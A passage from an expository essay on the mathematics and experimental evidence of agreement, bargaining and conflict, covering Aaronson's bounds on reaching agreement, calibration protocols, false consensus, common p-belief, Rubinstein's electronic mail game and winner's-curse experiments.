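A fight that would waste a tenth as much of the prize may take a hundred times as many messages to avoid. If each message uses up 0.00001 of the prize, 500 messages use up 0.005, which is worthwhile to avoid a fight that would waste 0.2. But 50,000 messages use up 0.5, far more than the 0.02 that the smaller fight would waste. Rivals might therefore reasonably skip a long exchange of forecasts when fighting would waste little.

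The figures in the table are upper limits, and tightening the proof lowers them by at least three-quarters. If side 1's chance of winning is p under the common prior, the average square starts at p² or higher and ends at p or lower. It can therefore rise by at most p − p², which is never more than 1/4, so the limits fall to 125, 500 and 12,500.

ε-agreement is also more than the sides need, because a gap in the other direction, with both sides pessimistic, only widens the bargaining range. On the other hand, a bargaining range does not guarantee a settlement, and this whole calculation assumes that neither side lies about its estimate.

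### Two-bit messages

An exact estimate can have endless decimal places, so counting announcements might hide the real amount of communication. Aaronson therefore imagines an onlooker, Charlie, who has the same prior as the two agents and hears everything they say, but has no private information. Both agents can work out Charlie's estimate at any time. Instead of a number, each agent sends a two-bit message, which is "high" if its own estimate is more than ε/4 above Charlie's, "low" if it is more than ε/4 below, and "medium" otherwise.

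In the example with two hidden armies, Charlie initially puts side 1's chance at 0.525. If ε is 0.2, the margin is 0.05. A strong side 1 estimates its chance at 0.70 and sends "high". This reveals that its army is strong, so Charlie raises his estimate to 0.70. A strong side 2 now knows that the true figure is 0.50 and sends "low". After these two messages, both sides put side 1's chance at 0.50.

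The number of two-bit messages is still on the order of 1/(δε²), but the proof has a constant factor of 3,072, which Aaronson did not try to reduce. For ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the bound is therefore about 1.5 million messages, compared with the two needed in the hidden armies example.

Some conversations between agents who announce exact estimates last nearly as long as the limit allows. In Aaronson's example, A and B each have a private list of coin flips, scored +1 or −1. Side 1's chance of winning is 1/2 plus a series of terms of size 2ε, and the sign of each term after the first depends on the product of one of A's flips and one of B's. A's first announcement reveals A's first flip, which lets B work out another term and moves B's estimate 2ε away from A's. B's reply reveals B's first flip, which lets A work out the next term, and the exchange continues this way because each message that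 settles one disagreement creates another. The chance of winning has to stay between 0 and 1, which limits the number of flips, but the conversation can still take on the order of 1/(ε² log(1/ε)) messages.

Aaronson argues that the agents in this example could finish in two short messages, but his proof does not establish this saving. Each agent would send a batch of flips at once, replacing more and more of them with random ones towards the end. He calculates the agents' final estimates as if every flip had arrived unaltered. With the random flips included, the estimates typically end up several times ε apart.

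A much faster method may still exist, because the strongest lower bound Aaronson proves for all protocols is only on the order of log(1/ε) bits from each agent. The bound comes from a case where the agents estimate the sum of two private numbers, so each has to tell the other its number to within roughly ε. For ε = 0.02, log(1/ε) is about six bits.

### Alliances and multiple forecasts

Allies in a fight may not all talk to each other directly. For N agents, Aaronson defines d as the largest number of links a message has to cross to get from one agent to another. Each pair of agents reaches ε-agreement with probability at least 1 − δ after on the order of Nd²/(δε²) messages. If ten allies all talk through one leader, d is 2 and Nd² is 40. If each can pass messages only to the next ally in a one-way ring, d is 9 and Nd² is 810.

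Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, extended the question to groups of N agents that must agree on M quantities to within ε and may not have a common prior. The later version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, states that in some cases any protocol needs on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits. The setting is meant as a best case, in which the agents are honest and cooperative, have unlimited computing power, and have common knowledge of each other's information partitions.

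The proof reuses the sum of private numbers, gives the agents a uniform common prior, and counts each pair of agents separately. That count looks too high for agents that can relay information. One agent could collect everyone's number and send back the total, which takes about 2N messages rather than a number that grows with N². For two rivals and one forecast, the bound is no more than Aaronson's log(1/ε), which is too small to be much of an obstacle.

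*Intrinsic Barriers* also describes a procedure that reaches agreement without a common prior, using on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. D is the number of possible states, which can double with every extra bit of information, so this upper bound depends heavily on how much the agents know. A lower bound that also grows with D applies to a narrower class of protocols, in which the agents first construct a common prior and no single bit changes the odds by more than a fixed factor.

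In this procedure, the agents exchange estimates until their beliefs fit a common prior, then follow Aaronson's method. If their priors really differ, as in the drone example, the first stage may never end, so the guarantee cannot hold for every pair of priors.

### The work behind each message

So far we have assumed that the agents calculate their estimates perfectly and instantly. But if each side has 100 bits of private information, there may be 2²⁰⁰ states to average over, too many for any computer to go through one by one.

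Agents with limited computing power could agree at once by ignoring their evidence and both announcing 1/2, so Aaronson sets a stricter test. The agents must imitate perfect reasoners so closely that a referee with unlimited computing power, who sees the true state and the whole conversation, could hardly tell the difference. Aaronson assumes that each agent can work out the chance of winning in any given state, and can draw random states that fit either agent's initial information. The agents then proceed as follows:

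1. Before the conversation, A draws many states that fit its own information. In each of them, B would have some particular information, so A draws many states that fit that, and so on. The result is a branching tree with one layer for each message to come.
2. When a message arrives from B, A gives more weight to the branches in which B would have been likely to send it.
3. A's new estimate is the weighted average of the chances of winning across those branches.

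This does not work if messages depend on sharp cut-offs. Suppose an agent should send "high" whenever its estimate is above 0.60, and a perfect reasoner's estimate would be 0.6000001. An agent that relies on samples cannot reliably tell whether the exact value is above 0.60, so it would often send "medium" where a perfect reasoner would always send "high". A listener who received "medium" would then rule out the true state.

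In Aaronson's solution, every agent, even a perfect reasoner, adds a small random amount to its estimate before announcing it. The amount is at most ε/40 in either direction, and smaller amounts are more likely. An agent whose estimate is slightly wrong then sends each possible message with almost the same probability as a perfect reasoner would, so small errors have little effect. The noise barely slows the conversation, which takes at most 2/(δε²) messages.

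The size of the tree does not depend on how much the agents know, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). When fighting costs 0.2 in total and δ is 0.05, this exponent is about 10⁸, so the number of calculations has tens of millions of digits even without the constants. When fighting costs 0.02, the exponent is a million times larger. Even if ε and δ are both 1/2, which requires very little agreement, Aaronson's method takes more than 2³⁶⁸⁶⁴ calculations.

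Aaronson accepts that the method is impractical but expects that others can improve it. It is slow partly because the agents cannot directly draw states that fit the messages they have heard, so they have to draw a huge number of states and give almost no weight to most of them. Real agents may be better at drawing states that fit. Aaronson also conjectures that the exponent could fall to 1/(δε²). That would be 500 in the first case, but e⁵⁰⁰ still has more than 200 digits. One question that Aaronson's work leaves open, according to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), is when agents can reach agreement with a feasible amount of computation.

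Aaronson's result therefore shows that agents can have vast amounts of private information without needing more time to agree. But they may still be unable to do the reasoning in a realistic time, unless the problem is small enough to solve directly, like the one with the hidden armies.

As Aaronson recounts, Hanson showed that under certain assumptions, if two agents with limited computing power agree to disagree about a fight, they must also disagree about something that does not depend on the state of the world, such as the answer to a hard calculation. They could try to settle that question first, but Hanson's result does not show how agreeing on it would lead them to agree about the fight.

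### Calibration in place of full Bayesian reasoning

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) shows that agreement takes the same number of messages under much weaker assumptions. In its setting, two agents, such as a doctor and an AI model, discuss a new case every day, each with different information about it. They take turns giving forecasts until these are close enough to each other, and then they learn what happened.

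Collina and colleagues require conversation calibration instead of perfect reasoning. For example, on the days when B forecast 0.4 in a given round and A replied with 0.6, the event should have happened 60% of the time. The same should hold for every other pair of forecasts, for every round, and for B's replies to A. Anyone with a record of the forecasts and outcomes can check this without knowing either agent's prior.

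If both agents are calibrated in this way, over enough days they reach ε-agreement within 1/(δε²) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days. The proof resembles Aaronson's. Given B's forecast, A's reply is right on average, so A's average squared error is lower than B's by the average squared gap between their forecasts. Squared error cannot fall below zero, so large gaps cannot continue for many rounds.

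Perfect Bayesians with a correct prior meet the condition automatically. Collina and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that converts any forecasting model into one that approximately meets it, whoever the other agent is. Agents can therefore agree quickly without the enormous trees that Aaronson's method uses.

The agents can finish even sooner if they only have to agree on what to do. In another version, each agent names the action it thinks best, and they stop when each considers the other's suggestion to be within ε of the best. This takes at most 1/(δε) rounds. When δ is 0.05, that is 100 rounds rather than 500 for an ε of 0.2, and 1,000 rather than 50,000 for an ε of 0.02. This version assumes that both agents have the same utility function, so it applies to a doctor and an assistant who want the same patient to recover, but not to two rivals who each want a larger share.

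Even the basic version is hard to apply to conflict, because the agents have to learn the outcome of every case. When two sides settle, nobody finds out who would have won the fight, and the disputes that end in fighting are unlikely to be typical. Countries also fight too few wars to build a useful record. AI agents that handle thousands of similar contract disputes would be in a better position, especially if they could practise on cases that a court had already decided.

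### Agents with equal computing power

In *Will AI Trade?*, Li and Deng (2025) argue that limits on computing power can cause trade even between agents with the same beliefs. Their main example is Matching Pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. In their version, each player commits at the start to a sequence of moves that repeats for ever. A player's computing power is the length of the repeating part.

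Suppose player 1 repeats heads, tails and player 2 repeats heads, tails, tails. Over six rounds, each move in player 1's pattern is played against each move in player 2's pattern exactly once, so neither player can time its moves to exploit the other's. Li and Deng prove that if two agents' computing power keeps growing but always differs slightly, they can get as close as they like to an equilibrium in any finite two-player game.

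If the two patterns have the same length, either player could switch to a pattern that beats the other's in every round. At least one player wins at most half the rounds and would gain at least half a win per round by switching, so no pair of patterns is stable. Even if players may use shorter patterns than they are capable of, one of them can still always gain at least a third of a win per round in Matching Pennies by switching, whatever their computing power.

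Li and Deng's mathematics does not contradict the no-trade theorem, because they use "trade" to mean a failure to reach equilibrium, not an exchange that both agents accept. Agents in equilibrium can still trade or fight. For example, players in equilibrium at Matching Pennies keep winning and losing, and Fey and Ramsay's unilateral fights also occur in equilibrium.

Equal computing power also does not make agents accept exchanges that they could refuse. Suppose Matching Pennies takes place only if both players agree, and each pays a small fee to play. Refusing in every round is then an equilibrium, however long the players' patterns are, because neither can start the game alone. Li and Deng's players also have no private information, so they cannot infer anything from each other's willingness to play, and the no-trade theorem depends on that inference.

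Li and Deng's result is more relevant to fights already under way. When one side chooses where to attack and the other where to defend, each wants to be unpredictable, as in Matching Pennies. Two AI agents with equal computing power and fixed patterns of behaviour could not settle into a stable way of fighting. But each could solve this by choosing its moves with random numbers the other cannot predict, which Li and Deng's model does not allow.

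## What agreement leaves open

Aaronson's bounds limit how many messages two honest agents with a common prior need to reach agreement, but they don't show whether the shared forecast will be accurate. Two agents can agree immediately and still miss something that would be obvious if they shared their evidence. Messages can also get lost, and then the agents may never have common knowledge of what they have told each other.

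### Agreeing without pooling evidence

Suppose that side 1 has massed its army at one of two mountain passes, and side 2 has left one of the two undefended. Each side chose its pass by tossing a fair coin and knows only its own choice. Side 1 will win if its army is at the undefended pass.

Side 1 puts its chance of winning at 1/2 whichever pass it chose, and side 2 gives the same figure. Side 2 learns nothing when side 1 announces 1/2, because side 1 would have announced 1/2 either way. The estimates are equal and common knowledge, and exchanging them again will not change them. But if each side named its pass, both would know who would win.

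*False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) calls this a false consensus. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) uses the same example, in which each side holds one bit of information, to show that agents who agree may not be accurate. An accurate estimate here is one close to what the two sides would reach if they pooled all their evidence.

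Each side's choice of pass is informative only when combined with the other's, so the two choices are complements. Two pieces of information are substitutes if having one makes the other less useful. For example, suppose instead that each side has a scout who is right four times in five about who would win, and the scouts make mistakes independently. The table gives the average squared error of a forecast of the winner.

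| | No information | One side's information | Both sides' information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two passes | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Two scouts | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

If both scouts name side 1, both sides start at 0.80. Their estimates match from the start, as before, but this time each announcement reveals what the scout reported, so both sides move to 0.94. If the scouts disagree, both sides move to 0.50. In either case, the two sides pool their evidence by exchanging only estimates.

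### When agreement implies accuracy

Frongillo and colleagues prove that agreement implies accuracy if the two sides' information satisfies a condition they call rectangle substitutes. Under this condition, one side's information must never be more useful to someone who already has the other side's information than to someone who doesn't. This must hold both at the start and after any messages that narrow down what each side might have seen.

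Under this condition, if the average squared gap between the two estimates is at most 4ε, each estimate's average squared distance from the pooled estimate is at most 10ε^(1/3). The cube root makes this a weak guarantee. To guarantee a typical distance of at most 0.1 from the pooled estimate, the typical gap between the two estimates would have to be at most about 0.00006.

With a version of Aaronson's two-bit messages, the agents can reduce the average squared distance to ε using on the order of 1/ε³ bits. For a typical distance of 0.1, ε is 0.01, and the proof allows up to a trillion messages. Frongillo and colleagues also show that a different protocol needs only on the order of log(1/ε) bits under the same condition. It also follows that agents who nearly agree will stay fairly close, however long they keep talking.

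The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the example with two hidden armies, learning side 1's army reduces the average squared error by 0.0306 for someone who doesn't know side 2's and by 0.0313 for someone who does. The condition therefore narrowly fails, but one announcement from each side still reveals both armies. Frongillo and colleagues allow for such cases by showing that a small violation raises the limit on the error by only the size of the violation.

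Kong and Schoenebeck assume that the agents' evidence is independent once the outcome is fixed, a condition that is easier to recognise. The scouts meet it, because once you know who would win, you can learn nothing about one scout's report from the other's. One scout's report carries 0.28 bits of information about the winner, and two reports carry 0.46, less than twice as much. The proof uses this property. If each of n agents has at most ε bits to add to what everyone has heard, then together they have at most nε. This bound fails for the two passes, where each side has nothing to add alone but together they have one whole bit.

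The agreed forecast can also be held to a weaker standard than the full pooled estimate. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the best rule of some limited kind that uses both sides' evidence. The main requirement is a "weak learning" condition, which says that whenever some rule based on both sides' evidence beats a constant guess, some rule based on one side's evidence must beat it too, if only slightly. The two passes fail this condition if the rules can combine the evidence in any way, because a rule that uses both passes predicts perfectly and a rule that uses only one does no better than a constant guess.

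Linear rules, which add up the pieces of evidence with fixed weights, always pass. It follows that when perfect Bayesians agree, their forecast is at least as accurate as the best linear rule on the pooled evidence, whatever their common prior. How much this guarantees depends on the case:

- With the two hidden armies, the best linear rule is never more than 0.025 from the pooled estimate.
- With the two passes, the best linear rule is to answer 1/2 every time, so the guarantee is worthless.

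Collina and colleagues also show why the agents need to exchange forecasts more than once. They construct a case in which the best rules are all linear, but no way of combining the two sides' first forecasts is as accurate as the best rule on the pooled evidence. A mediator who averaged one forecast from each side could therefore lose information that a longer exchange would have revealed.

### How much a false consensus can lose

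With the two passes, the agents do no better than guessing. Bedaywi and colleagues show that agreement can do far worse in larger problems. In one example, two agents each receive a random number, say from 0 to 31, and an outsider who has heard them talk must name the sum, wrapping around to 0 after 31. A correct answer earns exactly 1 if the answer is 0 and just under 1 otherwise.

Each agent thinks every answer is equally likely, so the tiny bonus makes 0 look best to both. They agree on 0 immediately, never change their minds, and are right one time in 32. If each had sent its number, which takes five bits, the outsider would have been right every time.

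The general result uses communication complexity, here the fewest bits needed for a good decision. If that number is C, agents who agree may earn only about 2^(−C/2) of what they could have earned, which is 1/32 for ten bits. Bedaywi and colleagues also prove that, if no reward is negative, agents whose agreement will never change earn at least about this share.

One proposal is for agents to report selected facts instead of exchanging opinions. An algorithm sorts each agent's possible observations into groups, and the agents then tell each other which groups their observations fall into. If a short and useful conversation exists, the algorithm can find, in a reasonable time, one that is nearly as useful, though it may need exponentially more bits than the shortest. The method assumes that the agents share the same reward. In a conflict, a side has no reason to report a fact if doing so will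 make it lose.

### How a wrong forecast can keep the peace

Rivals can avoid a fight without an accurate forecast, because the true chance of winning does not affect whether their estimates leave a bargaining range. The sides with the two passes each put their chance of winning at 0.5. If each would lose 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting, they can settle on any division that gives each side between 0.40 and 0.60 of the prize, even though one of them was certain to win.

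They may even prefer not to know. If both sides named their passes and could no longer change them, the side certain to win would demand at least 0.90. Beforehand, each side has an even chance of being that winner, so if both dislike risk, both would rather keep their passes secret and split the prize evenly.

A shared forecast can also be wrong because the common prior is wrong. Suppose both sides put side 1's chance of winning at 0.80 when it is really 0.50. If they can adjust the terms of the settlement, side 2 will concede more than it had to, but they won't fight. But if the settlement is fixed at an even split and either side can attack alone, side 1 will attack because of the mistake.

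Peace of this kind can end when one side learns more. Suppose side 1's spy discovers that the undefended pass is the one where side 1's army is waiting, and side 2 does not know about the spy. Side 1 now values fighting at 0.90, while side 2 still values it at 0.40, so no division satisfies both. Side 1 could prove its advantage by naming the pass, but side 2 would then defend it.

### Nearly common knowledge

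Even a simple forecast is rarely common knowledge in the strict sense, because every agent would have to be certain of it, certain that the others are certain of it, and so on without end. In 1989 Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed common p-belief as a replacement. An event is evident p-belief if, whenever it happens, every agent gives it a probability of at least p. A claim is common p-belief if some evident p-belief event has happened and, whenever that event happens, every agent gives the claim a probability of at least p.

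Monderer and Samet first limited the gap between estimates that are common p-belief to 2(1 − p). Neeman (1996), in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, halved this to 1 − p. The proof is another averaging argument:

1. For each side, take all the cells in which it gives the evident event a probability of at least p. Its estimate is the same in all of them.
2. At least a fraction p of each side's cells, weighted by probability, overlaps with the other side's. Let x be side 1's chance of winning across the overlap.
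3. Each side's estimate is therefore at least px. It is at most px + (1 − p), which it reaches if side 1 always wins outside the overlap.
4. Both estimates lie in the same interval, which has width 1 − p.

Neeman also gives an example that reaches the limit. With p set at 0.8, and with a fight as the uncertain event, it looks like this:

| State | Probability | Winner | Side 1 considers possible | Side 2 considers possible |
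|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | Side 1 | 1, 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2/3 | Side 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 3 |
| 3 | 1/6 | Side 2 | 3 | 2, 3 |

In state 2, side 1 is certain that it would win, and side 2 puts side 1's chance at 0.8. Each side is 80% sure the state is 2, so these estimates are common 0.8-belief. If fighting costs each side 0.1, side 1 will accept no less than 0.90 of the prize and side 2 no less than 0.10, which together make up the whole prize. If fighting cost any less, no division would satisfy both.

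### Small doubts and speculative trade

An empty bargaining range still does not make these two sides fight if fighting requires both to consent. Suppose fighting lowers each side's payoff by only 0.05, and the settlement gives side 1 0.90 and side 2 0.10. In state 2, both naively prefer to fight, since side 1 expects 0.95 and side 2 expects 0.15. But in state 3, side 1 would know it was going to lose and would refuse to fight. Side 2 can therefore conclude from side 1's consent that the state is 2, and it should settle.

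In *Common Beliefs and the Existence of Speculative Trade*, Neeman (1996) shows that the no-trade theorem holds even if the trade is not common knowledge, as long as the traders are certain to act rationally. This matters because a deal is common knowledge between two people who shake hands on it, but traders who send orders to a market maker do not yet know whether their orders will match.

Traders who doubt each other's rationality can behave differently. Neeman imagines a trader who reads the news every morning on the way to work. If the trader is late, a junior colleague may buy when the trader would have sold. To see how a small doubt can lead to trade, suppose that A and B are considering an even-money bet of $100:

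- In 98% of cases, the bet is a fair coin toss.
- In 1% of cases A is certain to win, and in another 1% B is. Only the trader who is certain to lose can tell.

If a trader who is certain to lose always refuses, the bet takes place only when it is fair, and neither trader gains on average. But suppose A thinks that whenever B should refuse, B will be late and the junior will accept. Accepting is then worth about $1 to A, and B can reason the same way about A. They will bet in the 98% of cases when both are at their desks and thinking clearly. If they don't mind risk, they would also bet a million dollars. According to Neeman, this can happen even if nobody is late, as long as some traders suspect that others suspect that someone might be.

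This does not carry over easily to fights, because both sides lose something by fighting. Suppose the sides can split the prize evenly, and fighting would set each of them back by a tenth of the prize's value. A side that otherwise has an even chance of winning will prefer to fight only if it believes there is more than a 20% chance that its rival has agreed to fight by mistake and is certain to lose.

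The averaging argument behind the no-war theorem gives a more general limit on how often fights can happen. A side that consents to a fight by mistake loses at most 0.6, the half share it gave up plus the 0.1 it loses by fighting. If each side makes such mistakes in 1% of cases, together they lose at most 0.012 per case on average. Each fight destroys 0.2, and neither side accepts an expected loss except by mistake, so at most 6% of cases can end in a fight. Small doubts about rationality can therefore make a lot of betting possible, but only a few fights by mutual consent.

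### Estimates known only roughly

Neeman's limit on disagreement applies when the agents are nearly sure of each other's exact estimates. If estimates can take any value in a range, the chance of any exact figure is usually zero. Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, offer a definition that covers such cases. A claim is (δ, ε)-common knowledge on an event B if two things hold:

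- Each agent can nearly recognise B. Some event that the agent can recognise exactly differs from B by at most a fraction δ of B's probability.
- The claim is true in nearly all of B, with exceptions making up at most a fraction ε of B's probability.

Suppose the claim is that each side's estimate lies in a certain range. Pawlowitsch and colleagues prove that if 3δ + 2ε is at most 1, the gap between the two ranges is at most (2δ + ε)/(1 + δ). If δ and ε are both 0.05, this is about 0.143. If each range is also 0.02 wide, the estimates can differ by at most about 0.183. Two sides that would each lose 0.1 by fighting therefore have a bargaining range. If each would lose only 0.05, the theorem doesn't guarantee one.

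The new definition covers more cases but can give a looser limit. For estimates that are common 0.9-belief, translating the situation into the new terms raises the limit from 0.1 to 0.3.

Another of their results limits disagreement based on how well each side can predict the other's estimate. If these predictions are typically off by 0.01, and the two outcomes were equally likely under the prior, the estimates typically differ by at most 0.1. Pawlowitsch and colleagues extend this approach to conversations over a noisy channel. In all these results, a little uncertainty about what the other side thinks allows only limited disagreement.

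### Messages that may not arrive

Coordinated action can break down much more easily than agreement on a forecast, as the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989 with the electronic mail game. The game's structure can also describe two rivals who would both like to stand down.

Suppose there is an even chance that a workable deal exists, and only side 1 finds out whether it does. If a deal exists and both sides stand down, each gains 1. A side that stands down alone, or when there is no deal, loses 2. A side that stays armed gets 0. If there is a deal, side 1's computer sends side 2 a message, and each computer automatically acknowledges every message it receives. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one is. Each side then sees how many messages its own computer has sent and decides whether to stand down.

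1. If there is no deal, side 1 knows this and stays armed.
2. If side 2 receives nothing, it is about 99% sure that there is no deal, so it stays armed.
3. If side 1 has sent one message and received no acknowledgement, either the message or the acknowledgement got lost. The first is slightly more likely, because an acknowledgement can get lost only if the message arrived. If the message got lost, side 2 is staying armed. Side 1 would therefore lose about 0.5 on average by standing down, even if side 2 stood down in the other case.
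4. If side 2 has sent one acknowledgement and received no reply, it is in the same position, and so on up the chain.

Neither side ever stands down, although the average exchange runs to 100 messages. By then each side knows there is a deal, knows that the other knows, and so on through dozens of levels. But however long the exchange, each side thinks the last message it sent is slightly more likely to have been lost than delivered. The deal is therefore never common p-belief for any p of 1/2 or more.

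Announcing the deal to both sides at once would help, though more acknowledgements would not. Suppose a third party makes the announcement, and each side has a 99% chance of hearing it, independently of the other. A side that hears it is 99% sure that the other did too, so the deal is common 0.99-belief whenever both hear it. If each side stands down when it hears the announcement, standing down is worth 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97, and neither would do better by staying armed.

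## Whether people infer from a rival's willingness to fight or trade

The no-trade and no-war results assume that each side works out what its rival's choice reveals. Economists have tested whether people do this, mostly with students playing for small sums. Many players do not, even after dozens of rounds. This failure can lead to more fighting or less, depending on whether a fight needs both sides' consent.

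### Buying from someone who knows more

In a task that William Samuelson and Max Bazerman published in 1985, a buyer makes one offer for a company whose value only the seller knows. The company is equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $100 a share to the seller, and it is always worth 50% more to the buyer. The seller accepts any offer that is at least what the company is worth to them.

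Suppose the buyer offers $60. The seller accepts only if the company is worth $60 or less to them, so the companies sold are worth $30 on average to the seller and $45 to the buyer. The buyer loses $15 on average per purchase. In general, an accepted offer of B buys a company worth an average of 3B/4 to the buyer, a loss of B/4, so the buyer does best to offer nothing.

*The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) reports results for 123 people who had no money at stake and 66 who did. In both groups, more than 90% made a positive offer, and most offered between $50 and $75. They typically reasoned that the company was worth $50 on average to the seller and $75 to them, so any price in between would be profitable. This reasoning is naive because it ignores what the seller's acceptance reveals about the company's value.

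Practice helped few people. In a later experiment that Thaler describes, 69 MBA students played 20 rounds for money and saw the company's true value after each one. Five learned to offer $1 or less, and the others showed no sign of learning.

The same mistake can also make buyers offer too little. *Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) analyses an experiment by Charles Holt and Roger Sherman that varied the range of the company's possible values. As before, the company was worth 50% more to the buyer than to the seller.

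| Value to the seller | Best offer | Best offer if acceptance revealed nothing | Average offer made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.03 |
| 1.5 to 6 | 3 | 3.56 | 3.78 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

In the last row, a higher offer attracts better companies, and buyers who miss this effect offer too little. In all three cases, the average offer was close to what someone would offer if they drew no inference.

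### What makes the inference hard

People might fail at this task because they don't think about what the seller is thinking. *The Origin of the Winner's Curse* (Charness and Levin, 2009) tested this explanation by removing the seller. Participants saw 100 cards worth 0 to 99 points, which a computer then shuffled and turned face down. They named a price and picked a card. If the price was at least the card's value, they paid that price and received 1.5 times the card's value.

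The mistake persisted, with average offers ranging from 29 to 39 points across versions of the experiment, although the best offer was still zero. The share of zero offers was 8% when participants got brief instructions and started with this task, and 40% when they got detailed instructions and had already played a simpler version with only two card values.

In the simpler version, every card was worth either 0 or 99. Offering 99 gave an even chance of gaining 49.5 or losing 99, yet many participants still did it. When Charness and Levin presented the same options to other people as plain lotteries, with the possible gains and losses spelled out, about 80% chose correctly. They conclude that people have trouble reasoning about a future event on which their payoff depends, whether or not another person is involved. This suggests that an adviser could help a leader more by setting out the consequences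 of each choice than by urging the leader to think about the rival's motives.

Professional experience does not reliably fix the problem. Thaler describes laboratory auctions in which managers from construction firms, who bid for contracts in their work, did no better than students. The experimenters suggested that the managers relied on rules of thumb that worked only in their own business. Charness and Levin cite a later study in which experienced traders mostly avoided the mistake in familiar roles but often made it in unfamiliar ones. National leaders rarely gain experience from a series of similar wars, so they may be more like the traders in unfamiliar roles.

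### Bets that nobody should accept

Zero-sum bets test the no-trade theorem more directly than the company task, in which every sale creates value even though the buyer loses on average. *The Compromise Game* (Carrillo and Palfrey, 2008) describes betting experiments by Sonsino, Erev and Gilat, by Søvik, and by Camerer, Palfrey and Rogers. Each bet has four possible states and goes ahead only if both players accept, which should never happen in equilibrium. In two of the states, one player knows exactly which state it is.

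Here is an example with that structure, in which the states are equally likely:

| State | Player 2 pays player 1 | Player 1 considers possible | Player 2 considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 30 | a, b | a |
| b | −20 | a, b | b, c |
| c | 10 | c, d | b, c |
| d | −5 | c, d | d |

If both players rely on naive estimates, they bet in every state except a, where player 2 knows they would lose. The argument against betting starts from player 2's refusal in a and works down the table, as it did with Milgrom and Stokey's five signals, and each further refusal takes one more step of reasoning. Because player 2 refuses in a, player 1 should refuse when the state is a or b. Player 2 should therefore refuse when it is b or c, and player 1 should then refuse when it is c or d.

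Experimenters can therefore see how far people reason by comparing how often they refuse in each position. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, 2009) found that people differ in skill and, in some games, act as if others reason less carefully than they do. It also found that people choose partly at random but are less likely to make a mistake the more they would lose by it. If this is also true of fights, people should consent to a fight by mistake less often when fighting is more destructive.

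Carrillo and Palfrey think people should find it easier to learn not to bet in such games because some players know the exact state, which gives the reasoning an obvious place to start. Their own experiment has no such starting point.

### A game in which everyone should fight

In Carrillo and Palfrey's game, each player privately learns their own strength, a random number from 1 to 100, and chooses to fight or retreat. If either chooses to fight, the stronger player gets 1 and the weaker gets 0. If both retreat, each gets a fixed settlement of 0.50 in some sessions and 0.39 in others.

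In equilibrium, players always fight. Suppose the settlement is worth 0.50 and rivals retreat only when their strength is below 50. A player's choice matters only when the rival retreats, and a player with a strength of 30 beats more than half of the rivals who retreat. Anyone above about 25 should therefore fight. But if rivals reason this way too, only those below 25 retreat, so anyone above about 12 should fight, and the cutoff keeps falling.

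The 56 Princeton students each played 40 rounds, with changing opponents. They chose to fight about 60% of the time, and in some sessions both players retreated in almost a quarter of the games. Almost all of them fought only when their strength was above a certain threshold, but they usually set this threshold too high. The table shows the median threshold and, in brackets, the most profitable one given how others actually played.

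| | Settlement worth 0.39 | Settlement worth 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 37.5 (17) | 45.5 (26) |
| Chooses first | 42.5 (15) | 42 (18) |
| Chooses second, after the rival retreats | 36 (18) | 38 (26) |

Players who had seen their rival retreat had lower thresholds than those who had to imagine it. This fits Charness and Levin's view that the main difficulty is reasoning about hypothetical events, but the difference in how often the two groups fought was only marginally significant after controlling for strength. Even the players who saw the retreat did not infer everything they could have from it.

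Experience made little difference. The rate of fighting rose between the first and last ten rounds in four of six comparisons, but never went much above 70%. Kindness is not a good explanation either. When the settlement was worth 0.39 to each player, two players who retreated got 0.78 in total, while a fight would have given them 1. Players also fought more after seeing their rival retreat, whereas people who wanted to return a favour would have fought less.

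These fights wasted nothing, because the two players together got at least as much from fighting as from settling. However, Carrillo and Palfrey prove that perfect reasoners would also always fight when fighting is wasteful, as long as winning is worth more than the settlement and losing is worth less. For example, if the settlement gave each player 0.60, they would still always fight, and each fight would reduce their combined payoff by 0.20.

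### One mistake with opposite effects

A variation on Fey and Ramsay's dice game shows how the same mistake can cause some fights and prevent others. In the original game, where both must agree to play, naive players accept on a roll of 4, 5 or 6 and perfect reasoners never play.

Now suppose that either player can force the game. If rivals hold back on a 3 or less, a player with a 3 cannot lose to any rival who holds back, so forcing the game is worthwhile. Once players with a 3 force the game, the same reasoning applies to players with a 2, so only players with a 1 hold back.

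| | Both must agree to play | Either can force the game |
|---|---|---|
| Naive players | Play 25% of the time | Play 75% of the time |
| Perfect reasoners | Never play | Play 97% of the time |

Naive players ignore what a rival's choice reveals, so they play too often when both must agree and too rarely when either can force the game. Since each game takes something off both players' payoffs, this mistake lowers their combined payoff in the first case and raises it in the second. Teaching people to reason correctly could therefore prevent fights that need both sides' consent but cause more fights that one side can start alone.

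People may find one of these inferences easier than the other. In *Adverse and Advantageous Selection in the Laboratory*, Ali, Mihm and colleagues (2021) compared games in which one player had private information with games in which neither did. Subjects behaved very differently in the two, which suggests they took account of what an informed player's choice reveals. More of them did so when they knew how the other player would act.

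Participants responded more when the other player's choice was bad news for them than when it was good news, and Ali and colleagues connect this difference to learning. In a conflict, a rival's consent to fight is bad news about one's own chances, and a rival's restraint is good news. If the result carries over, people will learn to avoid fights that need both sides' consent more readily than they learn to exploit a rival's restraint.

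### Cursed equilibrium

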